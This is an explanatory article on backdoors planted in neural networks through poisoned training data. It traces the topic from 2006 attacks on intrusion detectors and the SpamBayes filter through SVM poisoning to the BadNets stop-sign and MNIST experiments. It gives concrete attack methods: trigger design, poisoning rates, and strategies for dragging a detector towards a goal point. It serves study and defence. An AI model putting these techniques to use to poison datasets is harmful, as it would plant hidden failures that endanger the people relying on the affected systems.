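# Backdoor triggers planted in deep neural networks through training data

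## What a hidden trigger in a trained network is

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that the network shows only when its input meets a condition chosen by whoever planted the backdoor. For example, a classifier that reads traffic signs for a car might label camera images correctly nearly all the time on ordinary roads, but return "speed limit" when a stop sign has a small yellow sticker on it. The sticker is the trigger, the signal in the input that activates the backdoor. Returning "speed limit" is the target behaviour, which is whatever the model does when the trigger is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of this kind in *BadNets*, and the stop sign has been the stock example ever since.

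The definition has barely moved. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still describes a model that behaves normally without the trigger and gives the attacker's chosen output with it. Nor does the idea depend on traffic signs. TrojAI's *Introduction*, the opening page of a software project for studying these attacks, shows a game-playing program that boxes well until the trigger appears and then starts taking punches, and an object detector that reports a person as a teddy bear. (Many authors say "trojan" where others say "backdoor".)

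A useful trigger has to be rare. If yellow stickers turned up on every tenth stop sign, the classifier would fail in ordinary use and someone would investigate. A trigger is also more useful if the attacker can produce it at will, which is easy with a sticker and harder with a particular kind of cloud.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to exploit a mistake an honestly trained network already makes. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs. A backdoor attacker instead creates the mistake and exploits it later.

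Attackers usually create a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. In the stop sign example, the attacker would add pictures of stickered stop signs, labelled "speed limit", to the classifier's training data. Data poisoning can also have other aims, such as making a model worse at everything. An attacker can create a backdoor without poisoning the data, for instance by changing the network's weights directly.

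### Training on clean and poisoned examples

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit's output counts in the next unit's sum. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds them up with a constant and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. LeNet-5, an early digit reader, has about 60,000 parameters, and VGG-16, a later image classifier, has about 135 million, according to *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a review from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

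Nobody picks their values. The developer picks the layout of the network, gathers examples with labels, and runs a procedure that searches for parameters under which the network's answers match the labels. A loss function measures the mismatch on each example, and training tries to make the total as small as possible:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

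Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th image, $y_i$ its label, $F_\Theta(x_i)$ the network's output under parameters $\Theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $S$ the number of examples. Training rarely finds the true minimum. It starts from more or less random parameters, computes which direction to change each one to reduce the loss, changes them all slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

If the finished network treats red octagons in a particular way, it does so because that lowered the sum. The formula has no term for stop signs or for whether a label is true.

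Now suppose some of the examples are poisoned. The sum splits into two parts:

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x'_j),\, y'_j\big)$$

where $x'_j$ is an image with the sticker and $y'_j$ is the attacker's label. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024) writes the loss in much this way, with averages in place of sums, and calls the parts the clean task and the backdoor task. One set of weights can do well on both because the two parts concern different images. The clean part rewards "stop" for stop signs without a sticker, the poisoned part rewards "speed limit" for stop signs with one, and a network that can tell the two apart has no conflict to resolve.

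A small number of poisoned images can account for most of a network's training loss. Suppose that 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and that the loss on each image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the image's label in the training set. A network that ignores stickers and is always 99% confident in the true answer has a loss of about 0.01 on each of the 49,500 clean images, or roughly 500 in all. On each poisoned image it gives the attacker's label a probability of at most 1%, so its loss is at least 4.6, or about 2,300 over the 500 images. The poisoned images are therefore 1% of the data but more than 80% of the network's total loss of 2,800. A second network, which gives the same answers on clean images but is 99% confident in "speed limit" whenever a stop sign has a sticker, has a total loss of a little over 500. Training reduces the total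 loss, so it moves towards the second network.

This assumes that a single network can hold both rules, which isn't obvious. Gu and colleagues start from an easier design, in which one network classifies the sign, another detects the trigger, and a final layer switches to the attacker's answer if the trigger is present. But in their setting the customer specifies the network's layout and would notice a second network. A single network with that layout therefore has to do both jobs, and the attacker can choose only its weights. They found those weights by training the network on poisoned data.

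The exception seems to be easier to learn than the rest of the task. Li, Lyu, Koren and colleagues (2021) report in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that networks learn backdoored examples much faster than clean ones, and faster still when the attack is stronger. A plausible reason, at least for a fixed sticker, is that the sticker looks nearly the same in every picture, while the signs vary with distance, light and angle.

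### Comparison with backdoors in software

Ordinary programs have backdoors too. In *Poison in the Well*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2021) describes how attackers broke into Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and wrote a new password into the company's code. The backdoor's condition, that whoever enters this password gets in, was a piece of text in a file. It went unnoticed for two years because it resembled the debugging code that programmers leave behind.

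So people may not read code even when they can, and those who do may miss what matters. The same attackers also changed how the software generated one of the random numbers in its encryption, which Lohn calls far more subtle than the password. Still, a reviewer who thinks about the password line can work out what it does, delete it, and have good reason to believe that this particular backdoor is gone.

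A poisoned sign reader has no line of code that states its rule about the sticker. The rule comes from the joint effect of many weights, each a number such as 0.0317 with no comment beside it and no meaning that anyone can look up. A reviewer can read every weight without learning that stickers matter. Opacity here means this difficulty of telling from a network's weights which rules it follows. Berghoff and colleagues write that because a human cannot feasibly translate the inside of a deep network into understandable terms, defenders can essentially detect attacks only from the model's wrong behaviour, not by inspecting the model.

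That 2020 judgement needs some qualification even for the earliest backdoors, because a backdoor "spread over the weights" can be spread unevenly. In their sign classifiers, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons, in the last of the layers that extract visual features, that became active if and only if the trigger was in the picture. They found them by averaging that layer's activity over clean images and over triggered ones, then comparing the two averages. The procedure is fairly simple, but it requires triggered images, and a defender who has never seen the trigger doesn't know which two sets of pictures to compare. Where the backdoor sits in the network also varies between attacks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists both backdoors whose effects run across many layers and backdoors that an attacker places in chosen weights or a chosen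 part of the network.

### Why an ordinary test misses the backdoor

If nobody can read the rule off the weights, the natural thing is to test the network. Developers do this as a matter of course, on labelled images that they kept out of training. The result is the clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. The attacker cares about another number as well, the attack success rate: the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour. *SoK* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate backdoor defences, puts it as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, define two matching error rates, which they call standard risk and backdoor risk. In their notation, for a classifier $C$:

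$$R_s = \Pr\big[C(x) \neq y\big], \qquad R_b = \Pr\big[C(x') \neq S(y)\big]$$

where $x'$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added and $S(y)$ is the label that the attacker wants in place of $y$. Clean accuracy is $1 - R_s$ and the attack success rate is $1 - R_b$. The two come from different inputs, so a measurement of one puts no limit on the other.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 clean test images, all without stickers. An honestly trained network and a backdoored one each label 9,900 correctly, a clean accuracy of 99%. The attacker photographs 1,000 stop signs with stickers on them, and the backdoored network labels 970 of them as speed limit signs, an attack success rate of 97%. The developer's test contains no stickered signs, so its attack success rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined rather than zero. If the developer accepts any network that scores above 98.5% on this test,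 they will install the backdoored one in the car.

Even if the test set happens to contain the trigger, the accuracy score is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Suppose one real sign in 10,000 carries a similar sticker. A test set of 10,000 images then has about a 63% chance of including at least one such sign. But misclassifying one image lowers the backdoored network's accuracy only from 99% to 98.99%, adding one error to about a hundred others, most of them on blurred or half-hidden signs. It would take about a hundred stickered stop signs in the test set to lower accuracy by one percentage point, which is why the attacker wants a rare trigger.

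Unlike a backdoor, poisoning meant to make a classifier generally worse lowers its accuracy on clean data, so ordinary testing detects it.

A tester who suspects that the trigger is a sticker can add images with stickers to the test set, but the trigger could be many other things. Berghoff and colleagues count 2 to the power of 1,204,224 possible inputs for a standard colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Most of these are noise, and a defender can search more efficiently than by trying them one at a time. But adding more ordinary photographs to the test set only gives a more precise measure of accuracy on clean images.

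### The claim and its four parts

A common claim about backdoors runs as follows: it is easier to plant a hidden condition in a deep network by manipulating the training data than by other means, because deep networks are opaque. It sounds like one idea, but it contains at least four:

1. Opacity to the planter: a person who wants a sticker rule in a network can't easily write it into the weights by hand.
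2. Opacity to the defender: a person who receives the finished network can't easily find the rule by reading the weights.
3. Access to data: the training data is the part of the system that most people can reach.
4. Capacity: a large network has room for exceptions that have nothing to do with its main task.

Only the attacker's inability to interpret a network's weights would directly explain why backdoors are planted through training data. If nobody can tell which weights to change, it makes sense to let the training procedure find them. The defender's inability to interpret the weights would explain why a backdoor survives once it is there, but it would hide a rule written in by hand just as well as one learned from the data.

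An attacker's access to training data does not depend on how the network works internally. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, point out that traditional computer security tries to keep outsiders away, whereas dataset creators "often invite the outside world in" by collecting material from anonymous sources on the web. TrojAI describes crowdsourced datasets with a billion data points, too large for anyone to clean or monitor in practice. Li and colleagues classify attackers by what they can change. Someone who supplies a dataset can change only the data, so poisoning is their only option, however transparent the network is. A company that trains the network for a customer can also change the training procedure, and someone who supplies a finished model can change nearly everything except the system in which the user runs it. *LoRA as Oracle*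 (2026) calls data poisoning the most commonly studied and widely applicable route to a backdoor, and access alone might explain much of that.

Capacity is how many different input-output patterns a model can fit, including exceptions unrelated to its main task. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to the field's terms, cites work showing that neural networks can memorise randomly selected datasets. It also cites a theoretical result that a model has to memorise some training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy on new data. The guide raises both points in a discussion of privacy, but they also bear on backdoors, because a network that can store many one-off facts probably has room for a rule that changes its output when it sees a sticker.

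The four do not always occur together. If a short decision tree, a model made of a few readable yes-or-no questions, is trained on examples sent in by strangers, anyone can poison its data but also read the resulting rule. A carmaker that photographs and labels every sign itself may end up with an opaque network, even though outsiders have no way to tamper with the data. Somebody might invent a good method for writing rules into weights before defenders have one for reading them out. And a very small network could be as hard to read as a large one but unable to store the sticker rule without getting ordinary signs wrong.

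## Training-data attacks before deep learning, 2006–2016

Researchers were attacking learning systems through their training data about a decade before Gu and colleagues used a sticker on a stop sign as a backdoor trigger. They targeted spam filters, virus scanners and network intrusion detectors, and many of the models were simple enough to analyse by hand. Attackers can corrupt even small, readable models through their data, so a model's opacity can't be the only reason to attack it that way.

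### The 2006 classification of attacks

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues at Berkeley. Their running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that labels each event on a network "normal" or "intrusion". Experts used to write the rules for such systems by hand. Those rules often missed new kinds of break-in, so researchers had started to train the systems on examples of traffic instead. But traffic sent by intruders may end up in the training set.

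The authors reserve the word "attack" for an attack on the learner, as opposed to an intrusion into a computer. They describe each attack along three axes:

- Influence: a causative attack changes the training process through influence over the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and looks for weaknesses in the finished system, for instance by probing it.
- Specificity: a targeted attack concerns one input or a small set of them, while an indiscriminate attacker is happy with any error of the right kind. The authors treat this axis as a continuous spectrum.
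- Security violation: in an integrity attack, the system accepts hostile inputs as normal. In an availability attack, it makes so many errors of both kinds that nobody can use it.

Applied to intrusion detection, the axes give this table:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the system to let one chosen intrusion through | Mis-train it until it is useless to one person or service |
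| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train it to let at least one intrusion through | Mis-train it until it is useless to everyone |
| Exploratory, targeted | Find an intrusion, from a small set, that it already lets through | Find a set of inputs that it already gets wrong |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Find any intrusion that it already lets through | (no separate entry) |

An attacker could carry out a causative integrity attack by teaching the system to ignore a known exploit, or a causative availability attack by making it block so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off. Both are easier against a system that keeps learning from new traffic, because the attacker can influence every update. Barreno and colleagues warn that gradual attacks may be hard to detect.

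### Dragging a detector towards a goal

To measure how much work a causative attack takes, the paper analyses a deliberately naive detector. The detector represents each network event as a point in space, computes the mean of its training points, and draws a sphere of fixed radius $R$ around that mean (a hypersphere if there are more than three measurements per event). It classifies points inside the sphere as normal and points outside as anomalous. Periodically, it retrains by adding the new points it classified as normal and recomputing the mean. It discards the rest, so an attacker can't move the mean far with a single very distant point.

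The attacker wants the detector to accept a goal point $G$, such as a particular intrusion packet, which currently lies outside the sphere. The analysis covers a worst case, in which the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the detector's current state, and supplies all the new data. The best strategy is to place points where the line from the mean to $G$ crosses the surface of the sphere, since no accepted point lies further in that direction. Retraining moves the sphere a little towards $G$, and the attacker repeats the process at the new surface.

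If the training set holds $n$ points and the attacker adds $\alpha$ more at the surface, the mean moves by $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ of a radius. Adding 100 points to 1,000 moves it by 100/1,100, or 0.091 radii. The next 100 move it by 100/1,200, or 0.083. Later points move the mean less because earlier attack points have enlarged the training set.

A bound on the total follows from the fact that $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$ is never more than $\ln\frac{n+\alpha}{n}$. When these logarithms are added up over all the rounds, the intermediate terms cancel. If the detector starts with $N$ honest points and the attacker adds $M$ in all, the total displacement $D$, measured in radii, is at most $\ln\frac{N+M}{N}$. Solving for $M$ gives the paper's bound on the smallest sufficient number of attack points, $M^*$:

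$$M^* \;\geq\; N\left[e^{D} - 1\right]$$

If a detector has 1,000 honest points and $G$ lies 1.5 radii from the centre, the sphere has to move half a radius to reach $G$. $D$ is then 0.5 and the bound is 648.7, so the attacker needs at least 649 points. If $G$ lies three radii out, $D$ is 2 and the bound is 6,389.06, so the attacker needs at least 6,390 points.

An attacker needs somewhat fewer points if the attack is spread over more rounds of retraining. Moving the sphere half a radius takes 1,000 points in a single batch, 778 in two well-chosen batches, and 650 if the detector retrains after every point. No single batch can move it two radii, because each round moves it less than one radius. The amount of honest data matters far more than the number of rounds. If the detector starts with none, four attack points are enough to move the sphere two radii (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 is a little over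 2).

The paper offers the sphere as an illustration and notes that a fuller model would include honest data arriving during the attack. But members of the same group later found similar behaviour in a more realistic detector, described in Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), *Adversarial Machine Learning*. (The later NIST guide has the same title.) This detector learned how traffic normally varied across the 54 links of Abilene, a backbone network, and flagged whatever didn't fit. An attacker who planned to flood one route could first send junk traffic along it, so that large swings on that route came to look normal. When the junk raised average traffic on the links by 10%, the share of later floods that the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%.

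In a slower version of the attack, the attacker increased the junk traffic a little each week. The detector was retrained weekly without the traffic it had flagged, yet it missed more and more attacks. With weekly increases of 5% or 15%, the miss rate rose significantly within a few weeks. Smaller increases took many weeks but were harder to notice.

### Why a simple model moves its whole boundary

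Only the sphere's centre can change, so the sphere cannot accept $G$ and leave everything else as it was. Any shift that brings $G$ inside also brings in a region around $G$ and pushes out a region on the opposite side. In two dimensions, moving a disc by half its radius leaves about 31% of its original area outside, and moving it by two radii leaves all of it outside. If legitimate traffic still looks as it did before the attack, the detector will flag every legitimate event after the larger shift, and someone will investigate.

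A lookup table, at the other extreme, stores a label for each training point. Barreno and colleagues mention it as the limiting case of a model that is too flexible. One false entry changes the answer for only one input. But a table is useless on inputs it hasn't seen, so an attacker who poisoned it with photographs of stickered stop signs would gain nothing when a car encountered a new stickered sign.

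A backdoored model has to be flexible enough to treat stickered signs differently from other signs, and it has to generalize well enough to do so in new photographs. Capacity, one of the four parts of the claim about backdoors, concerns this flexibility. Formal results on how much capacity a network needs came only in the 2020s.

The 2006 paper has its own version of this trade-off, in a discussion of defences that the authors call speculative. One defence is regularisation, which adds a penalty for complicated models to the training objective:

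$$f^* = \arg\min_{f} \Big\{ \sum_{i} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda J(f) \Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on each example, $J(f)$ measures the complexity of the model $f$ (the sum of its squared parameters, for instance), and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to $J(f)$. A large $\lambda$ gives a smoother model with fewer irregularities for an attacker to exploit, but it also reduces the influence of honest data. The paper describes a tension between expressivity and constraint: a learner with more built-in knowledge adapts less well, while one that relies more on its data is easier to attack.

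They suggest two other defences against causative attacks. A test set of known intrusions, their variants and similar random points could reveal tampering if the trained system got suspiciously many of them wrong. Randomising the position of the boundary would make a targeted attack take more work, but would also increase ordinary errors.

### Triggers and opacity in the 2006 paper

A sticker trigger fits the causative integrity class well. The attacker influences the training data, and the system then accepts something harmful. The attack is somewhere between targeted and indiscriminate, because it works on any stop sign with the sticker.

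Barreno and colleagues describe an attacker who wants the system to accept a certain point as it is, and who has no trigger to attach to other inputs. They mention neural networks only in a list of function classes that a learner might use, along with linear functions, polynomials and Boolean functions. They add that people typically choose simple classes, such as linear functions, to avoid overfitting.

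The paper doesn't argue from opacity either, and the passage that comes closest treats opacity as an obstacle to exploratory attacks. According to the paper, some algorithms translate raw data into an abstract space and classify it there, and the translation is often hard to reason about. An attacker who knows exactly where the decision boundary lies may therefore still find it computationally difficult to construct an input that the system gets wrong. The paper doesn't argue that attackers frustrated in this way will turn to the training data instead, though one could build that argument on the passage.

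The paper is good evidence that access to data matters, because it shows that someone who can supply training examples can steer even a very simple learner. The tension between expressivity and constraint supports the point about capacity more loosely. The paper does not show that attackers poison data because they can't edit a model by hand, or that poisoning succeeds because defenders can't read the result.

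*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), the group's longer treatment, accommodates triggers more easily, though probably not by design. It describes a causative attack as a game in which the defender chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker chooses two procedures, one for shaping the training data and another for shaping the trained system's inputs. A backdoor attacker uses both, for example by poisoning photographs during training and later placing a sticker on the road.

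Their example of a causative integrity attack is a spammer who prepares a filter for a later campaign. The sales pitch will be "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", so the spammer first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts words and ignores their order treats the two messages as identical. The first message is harmless, so "not spam" is the correct label for it. This makes the attack an early case of what people now call clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example carries a label that looks correct to a human.

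An attack published by Newsome, Karp and Song in 2006, and recounted by Barreno and colleagues, is even closer to a backdoor. It targeted Polygraph, a detector for malicious code that changes its appearance as it spreads. One part of Polygraph learned a list of features that all had to be present before it raised an alarm. The attackers put an irrelevant feature into every malicious sample in the training data, so the feature was added to the list. They then left it out of the real attack, which went undetected. As with a backdoor, the attacker chose a hidden condition and planted it through the data, but here the condition was the absence of a feature rather than its presence. It also depended on an entry in a list of features, which is about as transparent as a learned model gets.

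### The share of malicious examples a learner can tolerate

The sphere bound applies to one naive detector. A more general limit is older, and both Berkeley papers cite it. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered a learner that receives each training example honestly with probability $1-\beta$. With probability $\beta$ it receives whatever an adversary chooses, and the adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the right answers and the learner's internal state. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it ends up with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on honest inputs. As Barreno and colleagues report the result, this is in general possible only if

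$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error rate of 1%, the malicious share has to stay below 0.99%. For 10% it has to stay below 9.1%.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of inputs are of some rare kind, and two candidate rules give opposite labels for that kind but agree on everything else. The adversary controls 99 of 10,000 training examples. About 99 of the 9,901 honest examples are of the rare kind, with true labels. The adversary uses all 99 of its examples to add inputs of that kind with false labels. The training data now contain about equal numbers of each label for the rare kind, and would look the same if the other rule were the true one, so the learner can only guess.

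Collecting more data doesn't help, since the adversary's share of it stays the same. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, this limit on accuracy holds for any nontrivial learning problem at any sample size. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the adversary's share as essentially a lower bound on the achievable error.

Keeping the malicious share below this limit does not guarantee safety from backdoors, because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the inputs that normally occur. The limit protects average accuracy but offers no specific protection on rare inputs. Kearns and Li point out that a learner can in effect ignore extremely unlikely inputs, since they add negligible error. Stop signs with the attacker's sticker are such inputs. A network that is right on 99% of ordinary signs and wrong on every stickered one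 still meets a target of 1% error. This is how a few dozen poisoned examples could be enough to plant a backdoor in a deep network in 2017.

### Poisoning a working spam filter

The Berkeley group also tried their ideas on software that people used. SpamBayes was a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads, and Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, set out to make it useless. The filter gives each word $w$ a score based on how often it has occurred in spam and in legitimate mail:

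$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the same share for the legitimate messages. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, then combines the most telling scores in a message (150 at most) into a number between 0 and 1. By default it labels a message spam above 0.9, legitimate up to 0.15, and unsure in between.

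In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends junk messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The recipient's spam filter trains on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, and every word in them then counts more strongly as evidence of spam.

The scores of rare words are the easiest to manipulate. For example, in a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in two legitimate messages and no spam has a raw score of 0. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.98. If the attack messages also contain a common word, one that occurs in 3,000 legitimate messages and 1,500 spam messages, its score rises only from 0.33 to 0.34. Huang and colleagues give this as a main reason for the filter's vulnerability, because although any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in the next message, several rare words probably will.

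With a training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages (about 1%) built from the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of internet newsgroup posts made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary did less damage because it lacks the slang and misspellings in real mail. Nelson and colleagues note that the attack messages are so long that the 1% figure understates how much text the attack adds. At 2% of messages, the newsgroup version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail together.

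They also tested a focused attack, which targets one future message. A dishonest contractor might send a customer junk mail full of a rival's company, product and employee names, so that the customer's spam filter, once trained on that mail, hides the rival's bid. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target message, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets.

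As a defence, the group proposed Reject On Negative Impact. The defender trains a filter with and without each new message, compares the two on a quiz set of labelled mail, and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse. The 2010 article gives results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack messages making up 1% of the training data:

| Attack | Correctly classified as legitimate, no defence | With the defence |
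|---|---|---|
| None | 97% of legitimate mail | 95% |
| English dictionary | 66% of legitimate mail | 95% |
| Newsgroup words | 47% of legitimate mail | 95% |
| Every possible word | 4.6% of legitimate mail | 95% |
| Focused, half the words guessed | 5.8% of target messages | 19% |
| Focused, all the words guessed | 0% of target messages | 21% |

The defence caught every dictionary message, although it made training about a hundred times slower. It mostly failed against the focused attack, removing only a quarter of the attack messages even when the attacker knew every word of the target. The authors think this is probably because the target needn't resemble anything in the quiz set, so the damage doesn't show up there. A poisoned photograph that doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images would presumably pass this kind of screening for the same reason.

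Even a simple model such as SpamBayes could contain a hidden condition. It keeps a separate score for each word, so changing one score doesn't affect the others. If some invented words occurred only in mail that the filter had learned as legitimate, they would count in favour of any later message that contained them. The words would then act as a crude trigger, even though anyone can read the filter's scores.

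Nelson and colleagues assumed that attack mail is always labelled spam, but remarked that attackers who could get it labelled legitimate might do more damage. Huang and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect users to label spam as legitimate in a filter meant for individuals and small organisations. They noted that web-based mail was different, since many of its users may be malicious and could supply the false labels themselves.

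### Poisoning support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov wrote in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that researchers had until then studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors, though they seem not to have counted the spam filter. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that keeps as wide a margin as it can. Only the training points on the margin or on the wrong side of it affect the boundary's position, so one well-placed bad point can have a lot of influence.

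To find such a point, the attacker copied a training example and gave it the wrong label. Because the trained machine changes smoothly as that point moves, the attacker could compute which small change to the point would most increase the machine's errors on a separate set of examples. The attacker made that change, retrained the machine and repeated the process until the errors stopped growing.

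"Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (2012) tested optimised attack images on classifiers trained to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, from 100 training images. Adding a single attack image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%, a much larger effect than that of a random mislabelled image. The changes to the optimised images were recognisable. For example, the bottom of a 7 labelled "1" straightened until it resembled a 1.

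The attacker in these experiments knows the learning algorithm and the training data, though the paper suggests that the attacker could use a substitute dataset from the same source instead. The paper considers the need to control the labels a more important practical limitation. Where trusted people label the data, an attacker can submit any image but can't count on it getting the wrong label.

*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) defines the goal of poisoning as making the classifier mislabel as many test samples as possible, and assumes that the attacker does not alter the test data. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, alters some of the test inputs and wants the model to classify the rest correctly.

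## The first triggers planted in deep networks, 2017

In August 2017, Gu and colleagues at New York University described a traffic sign classifier that misread a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. In December, a group at Berkeley described face recognition networks that misidentified anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as someone else. Both groups planted their triggers by poisoning the training data, but they chose this method for different reasons.

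### Weights for a layout that someone else chose

The attacker in the New York paper is a company that trains networks for paying customers. Training a large image classifier could take weeks on many graphics processors. Gu and colleagues note that the price of a 16-processor machine on Amazon's cloud rose to $144 an hour, the maximum possible, shortly before a conference deadline in 2017. So a customer describes the network they want (how many layers, how large, which non-linear function), and the company trains it and sends back the parameters. The customer tests the network on images the company has never seen and accepts it if its accuracy is high enough.

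The customer chose the layout, so the company can't attach a separate trigger detector and has to get the same effect from the weights alone. Gu and colleagues label the design with a separate detector invalid in the 2019 journal version of the paper.

Nobody knew beforehand which weights would produce a backdoor, or whether a standard network had enough capacity for one. Gu and colleagues describe training on poisoned data as a way to compute these weights from a training set, a trigger and an architecture.

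This is the closest the early literature comes to claiming that people plant triggers through data because networks are opaque. Gu and colleagues never say that writing the weights by hand would be harder, though readers could easily take their argument to be that suitable weights exist, the attacker can't write them down, and training finds them. Their list of things the attacker may do even includes setting the parameters directly, and they didn't try both methods and compare them. Later researchers did write triggers into weights by hand. Gu and colleagues would probably have tried training first in any case, because that is how everyone finds weights, with or without a backdoor.

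BadNets mentions the opacity of neural networks only as a problem for the defender. Its abstract calls backdoors stealthy "because the behavior of neural networks is difficult to explicate".

The poisoned dataset in this scenario never leaves the company's computers, so the attacker can include as many poisoned images as they like and doesn't need to disguise them. In Barreno and colleagues' terms, this is a causative attack, but the attacker controls the whole training process rather than just some of the examples.

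### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter gives a large output wherever the image matches its pattern. After training on clean data, the network classified 99.5% of digits correctly.

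The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner was always dark in the original images, so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the attacker's labels, and trained the network on both the originals and the copies.

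In the single-target attacks, the attacker wanted one digit with the trigger to be read as one particular wrong digit. Gu and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs, using the single-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network trained on clean data, and in some cases it was 0.05 points lower. The networks failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and this highest rate came from the attack meant to make the network read a 1 as a 5.

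A more ambitious attack changed every digit at once, so that with the trigger present a 0 became a 1, a 1 became a 2, and so on. The backdoored network got 0.48% of clean digits wrong, against 0.50% for a network trained only on clean data, and failed to give the attacker's answer on 0.56% of triggered digits. Judging by its layer sizes, it has fewer than 300,000 parameters, so even a small network could learn a second set of labels for the whole task. This may be easier than it sounds, because the network has to recognise the digit either way and only the last step differs.

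In some runs, training didn't converge until Gu and colleagues changed settings such as the step size. A company that runs the training can change these settings, but an attacker who can only slip images into someone else's dataset can't, so these near-perfect figures may not hold for that attacker.

When Gu and colleagues drew the first-layer filters as small pictures, they could point to some that had specialised in detecting the trigger. The layer has only 16 filters of 25 weights each, so a person can inspect them all in a minute. But Gu and colleagues already knew what the trigger was, and they didn't test whether someone who had never seen it would pick out the same filters. A bright pixel in a fixed position is also about the easiest trigger to find.

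They tried poisoning 10%, 33% and 50% of the training data. More poison made the trigger more reliable and the network slightly worse at reading clean digits, but 10% was enough. They didn't look closely for the minimum, and *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) points out that it mattered less in their setting, where the attacker trains the model. That paper repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and needed only about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the dataset.

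### Stop signs

For the traffic signs, Gu and colleagues used a larger network that finds the signs in a photograph taken from a car and classifies them. They trained it on 8,612 American images, with stop, speed limit and warning signs as the three classes. They digitally pasted three triggers onto the signs, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and one of a flower. They scaled each trigger to the size of the sign but couldn't tilt it to match the sign's angle, because the dataset didn't record angles.

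| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs classified correctly | 89.7% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Clean speed limit signs classified correctly | 88.3% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 84.7% |
| Clean warning signs classified correctly | 91.0% | 93.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |
| Average over clean signs | 90.0% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 90.2% |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limit signs | not measured | 90.3% | 94.2% | 93.7% |

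The backdoored networks responded to a sticker about as reliably as the clean network recognised a plain stop sign. Some of them were also easier to notice than the averages suggest. Gu and colleagues report a loss of less than 1% on clean images, which holds for the yellow square and the flower, but the network with the bomb trigger lost 2.9 points. Its accuracy on speed limit signs, the class the attacker chose as the false answer, fell by 12 points. A customer who checked each class separately might have rejected that network, but the threat model assumes that the customer checks only overall accuracy.

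Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a picture of it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph of one sign is enough to show that a pasted square can stand in for a real note, but it doesn't give a success rate. (They removed the note afterwards and made sure that no cars were around.)

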